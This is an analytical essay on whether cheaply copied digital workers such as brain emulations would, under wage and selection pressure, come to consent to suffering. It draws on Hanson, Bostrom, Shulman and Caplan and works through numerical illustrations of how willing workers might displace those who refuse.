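# Digital Workers Who Consent to Suffering Under Economic and Evolutionary Pressure

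## Copied workers, subsistence wages and consent to suffering

A digital worker is any mind that runs as software and does paid or assigned work. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) argued that such workers would multiply quickly because copying them is cheap, that their wages would fall a long way, and that those willing to live on hard terms would come to dominate. If he is right, letting each mind waive its own protection could undermine a law against making digital minds suffer. The minds that waive it could be the ones that find work and pay for further copies, while the rest drop out of the market. Eventually nearly every worker would consent, and it would be hard to say how much that consent should count.

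### What an emulation is

Most writing on this subject concerns one kind of digital worker, the emulation, which is software that reproduces the working of a particular human brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes the basic idea as scanning one brain in detail and building a software model that behaves in essentially the same way. It distinguishes this from simulation, which matches only the brain's outward results. An emulation also matches the internal chain of causes that produced them, at some chosen level of detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it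 would probably make something up. An emulation would either find the memory or report that there was none.

Sandberg and Bostrom suppose that a brain could be emulated from a full record of its parts and the rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, without a theory of how thought works. Hanson compares this to porting a program, which an engineer who knows the language can move to a new machine without understanding what the code does. An emulated worker would therefore have the whole mind of the person copied, including their skills, attachments and dislike of pain, and its makers would have only a rough idea of how to remove any of these.

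No human emulation exists. Zanichelli and colleagues put work on both mice and humans at the proof-of-concept stage. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses (the junctions between nerve cells) is about one cubic millimetre of cortex. Researchers identified roughly 16,000 cells in it and had fully checked 104 neurons. In September 2026 Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a map of a male fruit fly's brain, which it called the largest brain map to date. Turning a wiring map into a running model also takes further work. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company Eon Systems, whose long-term goal is to emulate a human brain, says it has connected a model of a fly's brain, with over 125,000 neurons, to a simulated body, but it had not released the part that connects the two.

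Hanson grants that some people will doubt that an emulation feels anything, and replies that it must at least act as if it feels, since it must act like the original. That is true but doesn't settle much, because a faithful model with no inner life would act the same way. The scenario assumes that emulations are conscious; without that assumption, there would be no suffering to consent to.

### AI systems in the same jobs

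Hanson built his scenario on the guess that brain emulation would arrive before human-level artificial intelligence. In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* he estimated that machines would take two to four centuries to match people at most tasks, based on the rate of progress that older AI researchers had reported to him. That estimate now looks much too long. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad's collection of expert forecasts, emulations come first only if attempts to create minds by machine learning stall. The experts also considered emulations, if built, more likely to have experiences than machine-learning systems. So the digital workers most likely to arrive soon are those whose capacity to suffer is more in doubt.

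*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) tries to estimate how many digital minds there will be without deciding which systems can feel. It counts a system as a digital mind if it shows enough of certain observable traits: consistent goals, a stable personality, the ability to act in an environment, learning, and general intelligence. The median estimate is 4.8 million such systems in 2030 and 1.34 billion in 2050. The ranges are very wide, and the high estimate for 2050 is about 91 billion.

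Workers make up little of that median, which consists mostly of virtual friends, personal assistants and role-play characters. Shiller thinks "virtual employees" have a weak claim to having minds and scores them 0.36 out of 1, compared with 0.87 for virtual friends. Specialised tools may be able to do a company's office work without anything like a person, and the company has good reason not to sell a product that looks like a slave. Virtual employees and researchers do account for much of the paper's mean estimates, because the less likely futures in which they have minds contain a great many of them. Shiller mentions both Hanson's world of person-like workers and a world of impersonal tools as possibilities and doesn't choose between them, which seems right. The worry about consent applies only to the labour that minds perform, which could be nearly all of it or none.

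### What a copy costs and what it lives on

A copy is a running duplicate of a digital mind that starts with the same memories and dispositions as the original. The two then have different experiences and become less alike. All copies descended from one original mind form a copy family, which Hanson calls a clan.

Each human contract lawyer takes decades to produce, because each has to grow up and be trained separately. A copy of a trained digital lawyer can start work as soon as a machine is available, and all the copies share the cost of training the original. If that training costs a million dollars, each copy has to earn back a thousand dollars when there are a thousand copies, but only one dollar when there are a million. The remaining cost of each copy is mainly the cost of the machine.

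A subsistence wage for a digital worker just covers the hardware, energy and upkeep needed to keep it running, as a human's covers food, shelter and other bodily needs. The amount depends on speed, since a mind that runs twice as fast needs roughly twice the hardware, so comparisons between workers make sense only at equal speed. In *The Age of Em*, a book-length version of the scenario, Hanson (2016) expects competition to bring almost all wages to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities.

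A worker on such a wage is poor but does not necessarily suffer. Hanson points out that "poor" emulations need not experience hunger, sickness or grime, and that they could spend their leisure in luxurious virtual surroundings, which cost little compared with running the mind itself. A 2016 critique of the book at Econlib replies that he greatly overstates how good such lives would be. It also objects to his reminder that living at subsistence level has been normal for humans and animals, arguing that no parent would feel better on hearing that their child faced the same fate as almost every animal that ever lived.

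The parent is right to be alarmed, though much of what made historical poverty so bad was physical and need not affect software. Long hours are harder to dismiss, since Hanson himself expects emulations to work perhaps twelve hours of each day as they experience it. A subsistence wage does not necessarily make a worker miserable, but it certainly removes the financial cushion that lets a worker turn down a bad job.

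### Suffering, a ban and an exception

Suffering here means experience that is bad for the one who has it. Effort is different, since a lawyer may work very hard on a difficult contract and enjoy it. A damage signal that doesn't feel bad, such as a warning that a processor is overheating, isn't suffering either, even if it makes the system stop what it is doing. Painful work means work during which the worker suffers, not work that is merely long, dull or badly paid.

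A suffering ban is a law that forbids causing severe suffering in any mind, or creating minds that will undergo it. The rule against creating such minds matters more for software than for people, because an employer who wants a suffering worker may find it easier to make one than to hire one.

A consent exception lifts the ban when the mind that will suffer has agreed. A lawmaker might want one out of respect for a mind's own choices. Adults are allowed to run a hundred miles on blistered feet or volunteer for an unpleasant medical trial. A law that allowed such things for biological people but banned them for their emulations would treat the emulations rather like children.

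Copying makes even this simple clause hard to apply. Suppose a lawyer agrees to painful work on Monday, and that night the employer copies the lawyer and gives the work to the copy. The copy remembers agreeing, and it has exactly the same memories and inclinations as the lawyer. But strictly speaking it has not agreed to anything, because it did not exist when the lawyer agreed. A careful lawmaker would presumably require the employer to get the copy's own consent.

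All of this assumes that the worker can legally refuse. Hanson told io9 that supply and demand predict the price of labour but not who owns the labourer, so the economics alone cannot rule out slavery. A consent exception matters only where workers are allowed to refuse.

### Two copies of one lawyer

Hanson's example in 1994 was a contract lawyer, already running as software, who is deciding whether to accept an offer to pay for a copy of her. The example can be extended to two copies of one contract lawyer, with the same ability and running at the same speed on the same kind of machine. One, the accepter, takes painful work when an employer offers it, and the other, the refuser, turns it down. The refuser's work sells for 100 a period and the accepter's for 112.

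The extra 12 is an assumption, which a later section tests. Pain might add no value to a lawyer's work, or might make the work worse.

If running a copy costs less than 100 a period, both lawyers can cover their costs, though the refuser earns less. If it costs more than 112, neither can. At a cost between the two, such as 105, the accepter has 7 left over and the refuser is 5 short. So if wages are already close to subsistence, a fairly small premium can decide which of two otherwise identical workers stays in business. If running a copy cost only 20, the refuser could comfortably do without the same premium.

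Copies begin with the same dispositions, so something must have happened since the copying to make the two in the example answer differently. They may have had different experiences, or somebody may have altered one of them. They may also have tried to differ from each other. Hanson suggests that a member of a million-copy family would try all the harder to be different from the others, in its values as well as in other ways.

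### How a worker comes to say yes

An employer cannot tell from a worker's "yes" alone how the worker came to agree. This can happen in at least three ways, and Hanson's 1994 paper already contains versions of all three.

Wage pressure changes what a worker accepts without changing its dispositions. The refuser dislikes painful work as much as ever, but its running costs have reached 105, it earns 100, and nobody will lend it the difference. It takes the painful job because it would otherwise stop running. One could test this, at least in principle, by giving the worker the missing 5 unconditionally and offering the job again. If wage pressure was the whole explanation, the worker will refuse.

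Selection can make consent common without changing any worker's mind. If accepters can afford more copies than refusers can, their share of the population grows until most of the workers an employer might ask will say yes. Hanson expected the dominant values to be those of the few original people willing to work for the lowest wages, who value life "even when life is hard". He thought investors would speed this up by seeking out such people to lend to, since they would be the most likely to repay. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) applies similar reasoning to groups, describing pressures that favour bands of related emulations ready to sacrifice themselves for the band. An accepter of this kind would say yes even if it were given money.

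Designed willingness is willingness that a maker deliberately creates by editing or training a mind to accept a task. With emulations, the methods might be ugly. Hanson mentions the equivalent of drugs or even torture, combined with restarting the same mind from the same point to try again. He doesn't advocate this, and he suspects that ordinary human variety would make it unnecessary, but he thinks somebody somewhere would do it if it worked. An AI system whose whole character comes from training has no earlier person whose wishes the maker overrode, but the maker still chose what the system would be willing to do.

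These routes can combine. An employer might restart and adjust one copy until it agrees, and market demand would then multiply that copy. The routes still need separate treatment because an objection to one may not apply to another. "It only agreed because it was broke" is a serious objection to wage pressure, but it doesn't apply to a worker that would agree even if it had plenty of money. Anyone who thinks something is wrong in that case needs a different objection.

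Three questions follow. The first is whether painful work would sell for more, and whether copies that accept it would crowd out copies that refuse. The second is whether a worker's consent would count, either as a voluntary choice or as evidence that its life is going tolerably well. The third is whether an exception written for the unusual mind that freely chooses to suffer would end up covering nearly every working mind.

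## How cheap copying favours workers who accept bad terms

Refusing painful work threatens a copy's existence only if wages have already fallen close to its running costs. Hanson expects them to fall that far. His argument starts with a contract lawyer who is deciding whether to let someone pay for a copy of her. She doesn't care whether more minds like hers exist. She would keep her job, her spouse and her paintings, and the copy would start from scratch. Hanson thinks she might well agree if she expected the copy to find its life worth living. The copy could work as a contract lawyer too, so her decision depends mostly on whether its wages, plus interest on any money it started with, would pay for some minimum standard of living.

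### From one copy to most of a profession

The copy can start with no money. A lender can pay for its hardware, and if wages are high enough, the copy can repay the loan and still be glad to exist. The lawyer might enjoy the company of copies, but they would also compete with her for work. Weighing all this, she would agree to another copy only if it could expect some minimum income, and she keeps making copies while they can expect more than that.

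Hanson admits that many lawyers, perhaps most, would reject this reasoning, but a few who accept it are enough to drive down wages. Suppose contract lawyers earn 500 a period and a copy costs 100 to run. One lawyer agrees to be copied only if the copies will earn at least 300, another settles for 180, and a third for 110. As copies are added, the wage falls. The first lawyer stops copying when it reaches 300 and the second when it reaches 180, but the third continues until it reaches 110. The work now pays a wage the average lawyer would never have agreed to. Many of the original lawyers have lost their jobs, although there are more contract lawyers than ever, and a large fraction of them are copies of the third lawyer.

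The need for training would slow this down, because most people learn a job mainly by watching and working with colleagues, so even a fast mind can't master one overnight. A large family of near-identical workers would also lack diversity of thought, which would hurt it in creative trades (though Hanson thinks being standardised might help in contract law, because it makes a reputation easier to build). But the need for training wouldn't protect a trade for long. If the wage there covered a copy's minimum plus the cost of learning, someone could lend one copy the money to train and then make many copies of the trained worker.

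Hanson specifies in a footnote that he means wages per product, not per hour. A lawyer who drafts twice as many contracts on the same hardware can halve her price without living any worse. The wage argument predicts a low price per contract, but the lawyer whose copies fill the profession might offer that price because she puts up with the most or just because she is the fastest.

In Shulman's account, copying also raises running costs. People keep adding copies as long as a worker's wage exceeds the rent on a computer. The extra demand for computers raises the rent, and the extra workers lower the wage, until the two are equal. So even if hardware is cheap at first, workers may not keep earning much more than their running costs. Much of what they lose goes to the owners of the machines.

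The wage argument also applies to AI systems that aren't emulations. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom reasons that if machines can fully substitute for human work, wages fall to the marginal cost of a machine that could do the same job. An AI system that belongs to its maker may receive no wage, but competition between makers would push the price of its work towards its running cost. A maker with a clear lead could charge more, but the maker, not the AI system, would keep the difference. In a 2010 Oxford talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman applied his copying argument to intelligent software in general.

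### Selection on values

Hanson thinks copying would stop fairly early if everybody's values stayed as they are now, because few people who would make productive emulations would work for subsistence pay. But he expects values to shift, so that copying continues until pay falls to subsistence. At that point, a lower standard of living would reduce a worker's output so much that it could no longer afford even that lower standard.

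Such a shift is slow among biological humans because parents pass on their values unreliably and over decades. The rise in wealth per head over the last few centuries spans only about a dozen generations, so selection has had little time to respond. Copying removes both obstacles, so copies of a few unusual people who value life even when it is hard could make up most of the next population. Hanson expects lenders to seek out such people, looking for the "most extreme and pliable values".

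Hanson expects attitudes to death to shift as well. Suppose a new copy has a small chance of a very large payoff, but will most likely fail, run out of money and lose its hardware. A person who thinks of that as dying will often decline. Another might compare it to drinking too much at a party and forgetting the evening, because only what happened since the copy split off is lost. That person can take the gamble repeatedly, and if the odds are good their line of copies will grow, so Hanson expects the second attitude to become dominant.

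Copies cost money, so over many rounds selection favours the lineage that earns the highest long-run return on everything it spends, whether on new copies, training or leisure. Hanson therefore doesn't expect the poorest and most desperate lineages to take over. People who are too reluctant to copy themselves lose ground, and those who copy themselves wildly because they like the idea gain numbers for a while, then fall behind in both population and wealth because they invested poorly. He expects emulations to give up "frills", meaning consumption that doesn't raise later productivity enough to cover its cost, but not to become as poor as possible.

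This limits the pessimistic story, but it offers little comfort to a worker who refuses painful work. Rest survives if rested lawyers draft better contracts, and refusing painful work survives if it also improves the work. If painful work pays more, then by this accounting refusing it is an unproductive extra.

### Hansson and Stuart's model

Hanson relies on an economic model for the general claim that inherited values drift towards whatever sustains the largest population. *Malthusian Selection of Preferences* (Hansson and Stuart, 1990) models natural selection acting on people's preferences when population size depends on their behaviour. In equilibrium, every agent has the preferences that maximise biological fitness given the available resources, and the population is as large as the environment can sustain. The agents also follow what economists call the golden rule of saving, which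 means they behave as if they were maximising the sum of wellbeing per head across all generations, giving later generations the same weight as their own.

The golden rule is easiest to see in the textbook model of growth. If a generation saves nothing, its descendants have no tools or buildings, and if it saves nearly everything, they inherit so much equipment that they spend their lives replacing it. Consumption per head in a steady state is c = f(k) − (n + δ)k, where k is capital per head, f(k) is output per head, n is the growth rate of the population and δ is the rate at which capital wears out. Consumption is highest where one more unit of capital adds exactly n + δ to output. A generation that saves too little to maintain that level of capital leaves its descendants with less to consume.

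Collins (2013), in *Natural selection and saving*, thinks the main result should be obvious to readers, since it amounts to saying that people evolve to want what makes their lineage succeed. He also points out that saving rates in rich Western countries are well below the golden-rule rate. So the model may describe where selection would eventually lead, but by this measure humans haven't got there. Emulations might get there much sooner if a generation takes a week.

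The model supports Hanson's limit better than it supports a general race to the bottom, because patient investors win in it. Collins reports that Hansson and Stuart suggest harsh natural environments select for a taste for work and saving, which leads to a sparse population with a lot of capital per person. But their model covers parents and children and leaves out copying, lenders and employers. In *Evolved Preferences*, Hanson (1997) recommended the paper to people who wondered whether their descendants would want the same things as they did. It is good for that purpose, but it can't show whether workers would come to accept pain.

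### Eighty-two rounds of copying

The accepter and the refuser from the previous section, whose work sells for 112 and 100 a period, give a rough idea of the speed. Suppose one lawyer in a hundred is an accepter, all copies keep their original disposition, and every copy spends all its earnings on running copies in the next period.

The ratio of accepters to refusers then grows by a factor of 1.12 every round. It starts at 1/99, so after n rounds it is 1.12ⁿ/99. Accepters become the majority in round 41 and pass 99% of the population in round 82, which is about nineteen months at one round a week. All these numbers are invented, so this is an illustration and not a forecast.

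Accepters gain on refusers at the same rate whatever a copy costs to run. If a copy costs 80 to run, a refuser's earnings pay for 1.25 copies in the next round and an accepter's pay for 1.4. If it costs 105, the figures are about 0.95 and 1.07. Refusers therefore still multiply at the lower cost but die out at the higher one. When hardware is limited, growth in the number of copies raises the running cost until refusers start to decline. With only a million machines, an initial 990,000 refusers would fall to about 9,000 after 82 rounds.

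The starting share of accepters matters little. If only one lawyer in a million is an accepter, the same process takes 163 rounds, about twice as long. The size of the premium matters much more. With a premium of 1 instead of 12, going from 1% to 99% takes 924 rounds, or nearly eighteen years at one round a week.

The weakest assumption here is that the premium stays constant. As accepters multiply, they compete with each other for the painful jobs. If those jobs paid more only because hardly anyone would do them, the premium would shrink as the number of accepters grew, and selection would slow down. The premium would last only if suffering made the work worth more to the buyer.

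The example also assumes that both lawyers are equally able. A refuser who is 13% better at the job earns 113 and beats the accepter despite the premium. *“Evicting” brain emulations*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes how quickly such differences could change a workforce. Millions of copies of one programmer, Alice, fill a server farm because they are excellent at a particular programming language. When a newer language that copies of Bob know replaces it, the Alices can no longer pay their rent. The post predicts that this will happen repeatedly, as capital owners pay to retrain one copy and then replace the untrained copies with copies of the retrained one.

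Copying reproduces a whole mind, so Bob's attitude to painful work spreads along with his programming skill. If Bob refuses such work, refusers will dominate for a while, which weakens the prediction for any particular year. Over a longer period this may not help refusers much, because some copies of Bob will be more willing than others, and among equally skilled workers the premium will again determine who gets copied.

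### Workers selected to like serving

Bostrom takes selection for willingness further than Hanson does. He begins by doubting that it matters much whether a digital worker at subsistence is a free labourer or a slave. The free worker spends its whole wage on upkeep, while the slave's owner pays for upkeep directly, so neither worker has anything left over.

He then supposes that regulation gives workers more than subsistence. Investors would do best to create "voluntary slaves", who would have worked for subsistence anyway, by copying the workers who comply. With enough selection, and perhaps some changes to the code, the workers might even choose to hand any surplus back to their owners, in which case a minimum wage would accomplish nothing.

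One objection is that emulations have ordinary human desires, and ordinary humans don't give their pay back to their employer. Bostrom answers that he is describing a time when people have presumably perfected methods for choosing what a digital mind wants. He thinks an investor could get quite far even without those methods, by choosing from existing human characters.

In the comments on *Superintelligence 18*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, Hanson argued that the idea of selection for donating one's labour was fanciful and beside the point. In a competitive economy with low wages, he said, what matters is whether people are willing to create copies that will earn low wages. If a large fraction of people are willing, employers can find such workers without selecting very hard for that trait, and can choose them mainly for other qualities.

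Another commenter replied that willingness would be easy to find, and that this supported Bostrom's view. The commenter argued that some egoists don't identify with their copies, so they would agree to be copied with almost no assurance about how the copies would be treated. Once wages were low, other people would agree to extensive changes to their minds to avoid starvation, perhaps in return for only a promise that they would not be in abject pain. The commenter asked why, if people would agree to that, selection for eagerness to donate was so fanciful. Someone in the thread replied that workers near subsistence have little to donate, so nobody would bother.

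Hanson's rejoinder works for an unregulated market, where employers probably wouldn't need workers who donate their pay in order to get cheap labour. It doesn't address Bostrom's case, in which regulation has raised pay above subsistence and workers have something to hand back. Employers might want such workers then. The egoist example is the more troubling part of the exchange, because the person who agrees to the terms is not the one who will live under them.

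Hanson has a separate reason for doubting that the market would produce servile workers. In *The Future of Slavery*, a reply to the economist Bryan Caplan's claim that emulations would all be docile slaves, he concedes that if slavery were legal, copies of a single enslaved worker could fill every slave job. The supply of willing or helpless workers would then hardly matter, and the outcome would depend on what employers wanted. He finds little sign that they want docility. Personality research links it mainly to neuroticism, which makes people less productive, and the literatures on hiring employees and choosing slaves don't emphasise it much.

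That is good evidence against a workforce of cheerful robots, but weaker evidence about accepters, who don't have to be docile. A stubborn and ambitious lawyer might take a painful job because she wants the money. Hanson's own review found that slave buyers in the American South paid more for a guarantee that the slave would not run away, which suggests they cared about at least one kind of compliance.

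### Copies that accept deletion

Deletion is the best-developed case of selection for accepting bad terms. People's productivity varies enormously with tiredness, boredom and distraction, so Shulman suggests that an employer could save an emulation's state at its best moment, start a copy from that state whenever a short task came up, and delete the copy when the task was finished. He thinks this might multiply output several times for jobs of less than an hour. Employers could also try different teaching methods on thousands of copies, keep the best student as the template for the next batch and delete the others.

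A worker who objected to deletion would get in the way of all this. When wages are near subsistence, even a modest advantage lets one lineage outbid another for hardware, and the advantage here is severalfold. Shulman concludes that self-sacrificing groups of related emulations, which he calls superorganisms, would come to dominate an unregulated market.

Bostrom thinks investors could easily find suitable people. A survey asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical copy elsewhere, and more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives. Somebody who believes that may not mind much if an employer replaces them with a copy saved the night before. Others might regard deletion as death but accept it for a cause, as a soldier might. Bostrom imagines a worker who wakes up rested, remembering years of training and a pleasant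 holiday, listens to a rousing speech, and works eagerly until its deletion that evening. Workers who were neurotic about death would have been less productive, so nobody would have copied them.

In his reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson agrees that there would be some selection for people who accept an ending peacefully, but thinks ordinary contracts could achieve most of what Shulman expects from self-sacrifice. A copy would agree before its creation to start with certain resources and to end when it could no longer pay for itself. Hanson also thinks shared values are hard to maintain in a large group, and that a family which keeps returning to one master copy would lose what the other copies had learned in their different jobs.

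The *Evicting* post suggests that millions of Alices might not keep such an agreement when the rent came due, and might turn to politics or violence, with other threatened families as allies. If they did, capital owners would have a further reason to prefer workers who accept deletion. Hanson and Shulman agree that selection would favour such workers, but disagree about how strongly.

However, this argument is stronger for deletion than for pain. The productivity gain from disposable copies has a clear mechanism, whereas the 12 that the accepter earns for suffering is only an assumption. Also, a worker who thinks of deletion as like forgetting an evening might still refuse to spend an afternoon in agony.

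### Dispositions that don't last, and income from elsewhere

The 82-round calculation assumes that copies of an accepter remain accepters. But copies have different experiences, and one bad job might turn an accepter into a refuser. If one in a hundred accepters becomes a refuser each round, and no refuser ever becomes an accepter, accepters settle at about 91% of the population. If five in a hundred change, they settle at about 53%, and if more than about eleven in a hundred change, they die out. So a disposition has to be fairly stable for a premium of 12 to spread it. Shulman's disposable workers easily meet that condition, because their employer returns to the same saved state before experience can change their disposition.

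Accepters can take over even when the total number of copies is capped. They did so in the example with a million machines, where the population is fixed. If the right to run a copy goes to the highest bidder, the worker who earns 112 outbids the one who earns 100, however few places there are. A cap would still keep wages higher if it kept labour scarce.

Income that doesn't come from work could protect workers who refuse bad terms, depending on how they receive it. In Bostrom's simple model, families start with different amounts of property and choose how fast to copy themselves. Members of a family that copies without limit end up destitute, while members of a family that copies more slowly than its capital grows become richer. If the law protects property, the slower family can continue this indefinitely, and its members can turn down any job they dislike. If the state redistributes wealth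 to the faster family, whose new copies did nothing to deserve their poverty, everyone moves towards subsistence.

A flat payment to every copy would also do little to slow selection if copies could spend it on more copies. If each lawyer in the example received 12 a round, refusers would have 112 and accepters 124. Accepters would then need 91 rounds to reach 99%, instead of 82. A payment to each family would work differently because it wouldn't grow when the family made another copy. A participant in the *Superintelligence 18* discussion proposed a similar scheme, in which each group of related copies would receive a basic income and be responsible for supporting its own members. Another participant pointed out that the groups that copied most would still contain most of the minds. The scheme would therefore protect families that copied cautiously, but the typical worker would belong to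 a family that didn't.

### Copy families as wage cartels

Hanson's wage argument holds only if there are enough willing copiers that they "can't effectively conspire to keep their wages high". A copy family seems well placed to conspire, since its members think alike, have much the same skills, and could agree never to sell their work below a certain price. Hanson himself suggests that some families would control copying centrally so that they could charge enough to recover the cost of training. Software companies similarly sell a program for far more than the cost of another copy.

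A single member can break the agreement. Suppose the family sells its work at 130, a copy costs 105 to run, and one member has no customers and is about to lose its hardware. An employer offers it 110. Accepting is better than deletion, at least for a copy that minds being deleted. Unlike a human strikebreaker, who can do only one person's work, this copy can make more copies, and each of them can undercut the family too, until the margin is gone. Theft could have the same effect. Hanson warns that if pirates stole even one copy, there might end up being millions of illicit copies.

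A family of copies could use contracts to stop its members from undercutting its price. The family would pay for training, and each new copy would agree at the start to hand over part of its wages and not to work for less than the family's price. Lenders could help by refusing credit to any copy whose relatives had deliberately defaulted, which Hanson suggests as a way to protect loans. Such contracts might work well where courts are strong and employers can't hide an unlicensed copy. They would be much less effective against a copy that faced deletion anyway, since it would have little to lose by breaking them.

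Hanson doubted that loyalty could replace enforcement. In a passage that the *Evicting* post quotes, he points out that twins fight and ideologues split into factions, and he doubts that early copies would cooperate well enough to support strong cartels. Shulman's superorganisms would cooperate without courts, because their members care more about the group than about themselves and would hold back from excessive copying. But this means that the families best able to keep their wages up are those whose members would accept deletion, itself a bad term, rather than undercut a relative.

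A cartel that held together would still face rival families. If its work is worth 112 to a customer and the next-best family offers work worth 100 at cost, it can charge at most 12 more than that family. That money goes to whoever controls the family's decisions, not necessarily to its members. The family could use that margin to let every member refuse painful work. But if painful work is profitable, an equally skilled family more willing to do it would have more to spend on copies and training, and would gradually take the cartel's customers. An agreement inside one family can stop its members from undercutting each other, but it would have to include the competing families to protect refusers for long.

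## Whether suffering would make digital workers more productive

Accepters displace refusers in the 82-round calculation only because of an assumed 12% premium, which isn't obviously justified. Someone who buys a contract doesn't usually care how the lawyer felt while drafting it. Suffering can raise an accepter's earnings only if it makes the work better or cheaper, or if the customer is paying for the suffering.

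An employer might threaten workers with pain so that they try harder, but would be happy never to carry out the threat. Working at full effort might also hurt, though nobody intends it to, and an employer would gladly remove that pain if output stayed the same. A few customers might want the suffering itself, as a scientist would who needed a suffering mind to study pain.

### Choosing a worker's mood

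In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, a passage from *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) argues that present-day human moods are a poor guide to how digital workers would feel. People surveyed worldwide rate their own happiness at 3.1 on average, on a scale from 1 to 4. But the digital equivalent of drugs or brain surgery would make an emulation's mood easy to change, and in an unregulated market the owners of capital would choose the mood that brought the best return. So he thinks digital workers' moods would depend on which mood gets the most work done in each job.

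He leaves the answer open. Evolution has left most people at least moderately happy, which might suggest that happy minds do better. But a mood that suited hunter-gatherers may not suit an edited mind in a virtual office. Cheerfulness may also have spread because it showed other people that one was healthy and well liked, in which case humans could be happier than efficient work requires.

In his pessimistic case, workers get the most done when they concentrate sullenly or anxiously on avoiding mistakes, while happy workers waste energy and have flights of fancy that their employers don't want. He pictures somebody on a steep treadmill who won't get a break for 49 years, and who will die when it comes. In his optimistic case, workers enjoy the same cheap comforts that Hanson describes, and the best mood for most jobs is "joyful eagerness". He also suggests that advanced minds might not need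 pleasure and pain, because an explicit calculation of how good each outcome would be could motivate them instead. Competition might even produce workers who aren't conscious, in which case there would be no suffering for a ban to prevent.

Bostrom's argument assumes that owners can change a worker's mood without damaging its skills. The makers of early emulations might not know how to do this, but they could still choose whom to copy and when to save the copy. If mood costs nothing to set, an owner has no reason to prefer misery, but also no reason to give up a 1% gain in output to keep the worker happy.

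Expert opinion about the future welfare of digital minds is slightly optimistic. *Futures with Digital Minds* surveyed 67 participants, 52 of whom answered a question about the total welfare of all digital minds ten years after the first one exists. On a scale from 1 (strongly negative) through 4 (roughly neutral) to 7 (strongly positive), the median answer was 5 and the mean was 4.4. A fifth of those who answered expected a negative total. One reason participants gave for optimism was that happier digital minds might be more productive, more stable or easier to sell. Their reasons for pessimism included repetitive work and developers who care about usefulness and neglect welfare.

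This is weak evidence about productivity, since the survey didn't ask whether happy minds work better. The question covered every kind of digital mind, including companions, which are easier to sell if customers can see that they're cheerful. Nobody sees the mood of a copy that checks invoices overnight. Participants also had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system, built by 2040. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably has too many people who think digital minds are likely or important.

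### Caplan and Hanson on threats

Caplan and Hanson debated in 2016 whether owners would get more out of emulations by threatening them. Caplan starts from the claim that most people wouldn't see emulations as human, so the law wouldn't either, and owners could treat them as they liked. Morality and law aside, he thinks an owner's only selfish reason not to treat a worker as a slave is not knowing how much the worker can do. An owner who sets the quota too high punishes people who couldn't have met it.

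Caplan thinks copying would solve this problem. The owner would choose docile people to copy, then run a few dozen copies with life-or-death incentives and see what they achieved. Every other copy would have to match that or suffer "horrible pain". Caplan doubts that emulations would be conscious, so the prospect doesn't trouble him. But the threat would work only if emulations at least behaved as though pain mattered to them.

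Hanson's reply, *Oarsman Pay Parable*, uses the example of a galley whose boss can whip rowers who slack if he can watch each one. If he can see only the ship's speed, he has to punish the whole crew or nobody. If he knows only when the ship arrived, an oarsman has little reason to row hard, because the arrival time depends so much on weather and other accidents. Hanson says the same is true of bonuses, so this part of the argument doesn't count against pain in particular.

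Hanson next argues that workers know things their bosses don't. A ship's captain chooses a route based on the weather and reports of pirates, and an absent owner can't tell whether the choice was good. To get workers to use such knowledge well, an owner has to leave them better off than the bare minimum, which economists call paying an information rent. Hanson accepts that tests on copies would reveal a worker's general ability. But copies diverge as they gain experience, and in complex jobs most of what the boss doesn't know is about the circumstances of the particular task.

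The objections that apply especially to pain are about its side effects. Resentful workers look for ways to sabotage work undetected. Sullen ones lower the mood of colleagues and put off customers, and frightened ones think less clearly. Hanson finds this pattern in the history of slavery, where owners beat artisans, household servants and city slaves less than field hands, and paid them more. Caplan partly agrees. In a follow-up post at Econlib, he attributes the better treatment of domestic slaves to sympathy, but that of artisans and city slaves to poor information about their productivity. He and Hanson therefore disagree mostly about how much an owner of copies would know about their productivity.

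An owner might be able to learn more about a worker's effort than Hanson suggests. Suppose a lawyer spends an afternoon on a contract and her owner suspects her of slacking. The owner could restart her from that morning's saved state, offer a much larger reward, and see whether the second contract is better. That would test her effort on that task, not just her general ability. But the test takes as much computing as the original afternoon's work, and it doesn't work if the job involved a customer who can't be restarted too. The lawyer might also hold back in the test if she knew the result would become the quota for all her copies.

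Emulations' speed makes them even harder to supervise. A reader of Caplan's post, Peter McCluskey, pointed out that a human owner who checked once a day might see an ordinary emulation only once every three or four years, as the emulation experiences time. The owner could appoint overseers who run as fast as the workers, but would then have to motivate the overseers.

Another problem with Caplan's argument is that docility and threats are partly substitutes. He says in the Econlib post that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners don't have to spend resources on torturing and scaring them. So the better an owner gets at choosing docile minds, the less pain the owner needs to inflict. A commenter on Hanson's post asked why anyone would bother with torture when they could copy whichever emulations did best in each environment. Copying would replace threats wherever a suitable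 person was available to copy.

### Effort and care

In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson grants that the threat of pain plausibly made plantation slaves produce more, even though they were worse off, and he expects that a large emulation economy would have some jobs where the same is true. Plantation owners organised work to suit this method. Under gang labour, as the National Humanities Center describes it, they divided cultivation into simple tasks that an overseer could supervise closely, and field hands worked in lockstep under a driver who carried a whip.

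In *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective* (1984), the economic historian Stefano Fenoaltea treats labour as a mixture of effort and care. In his model, pain suits jobs that take mostly effort, such as hauling ore, and ordinary rewards suit jobs that take a lot of care, such as tending vines. One reason is that anger and fear raise arousal, and Fenoaltea cites psychological research in which anger improved physical but not mental performance.

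The following formula and numbers are only an illustration of the trade-off. Let output be EᵃC¹⁻ᵃ, where E is effort, C is care, and a is a number between 0 and 1, higher for jobs that depend more on effort. Suppose threats raise effort by 50% and reduce care by 30%. Output then rises by about 39% in a job with a = 0.9 and falls by about 12% in a job with a = 0.3. Not counting the cost of supervision, threats leave output unchanged when a is about 0.47 and raise it by 12%, the accepter's premium, when a is about 0.62.

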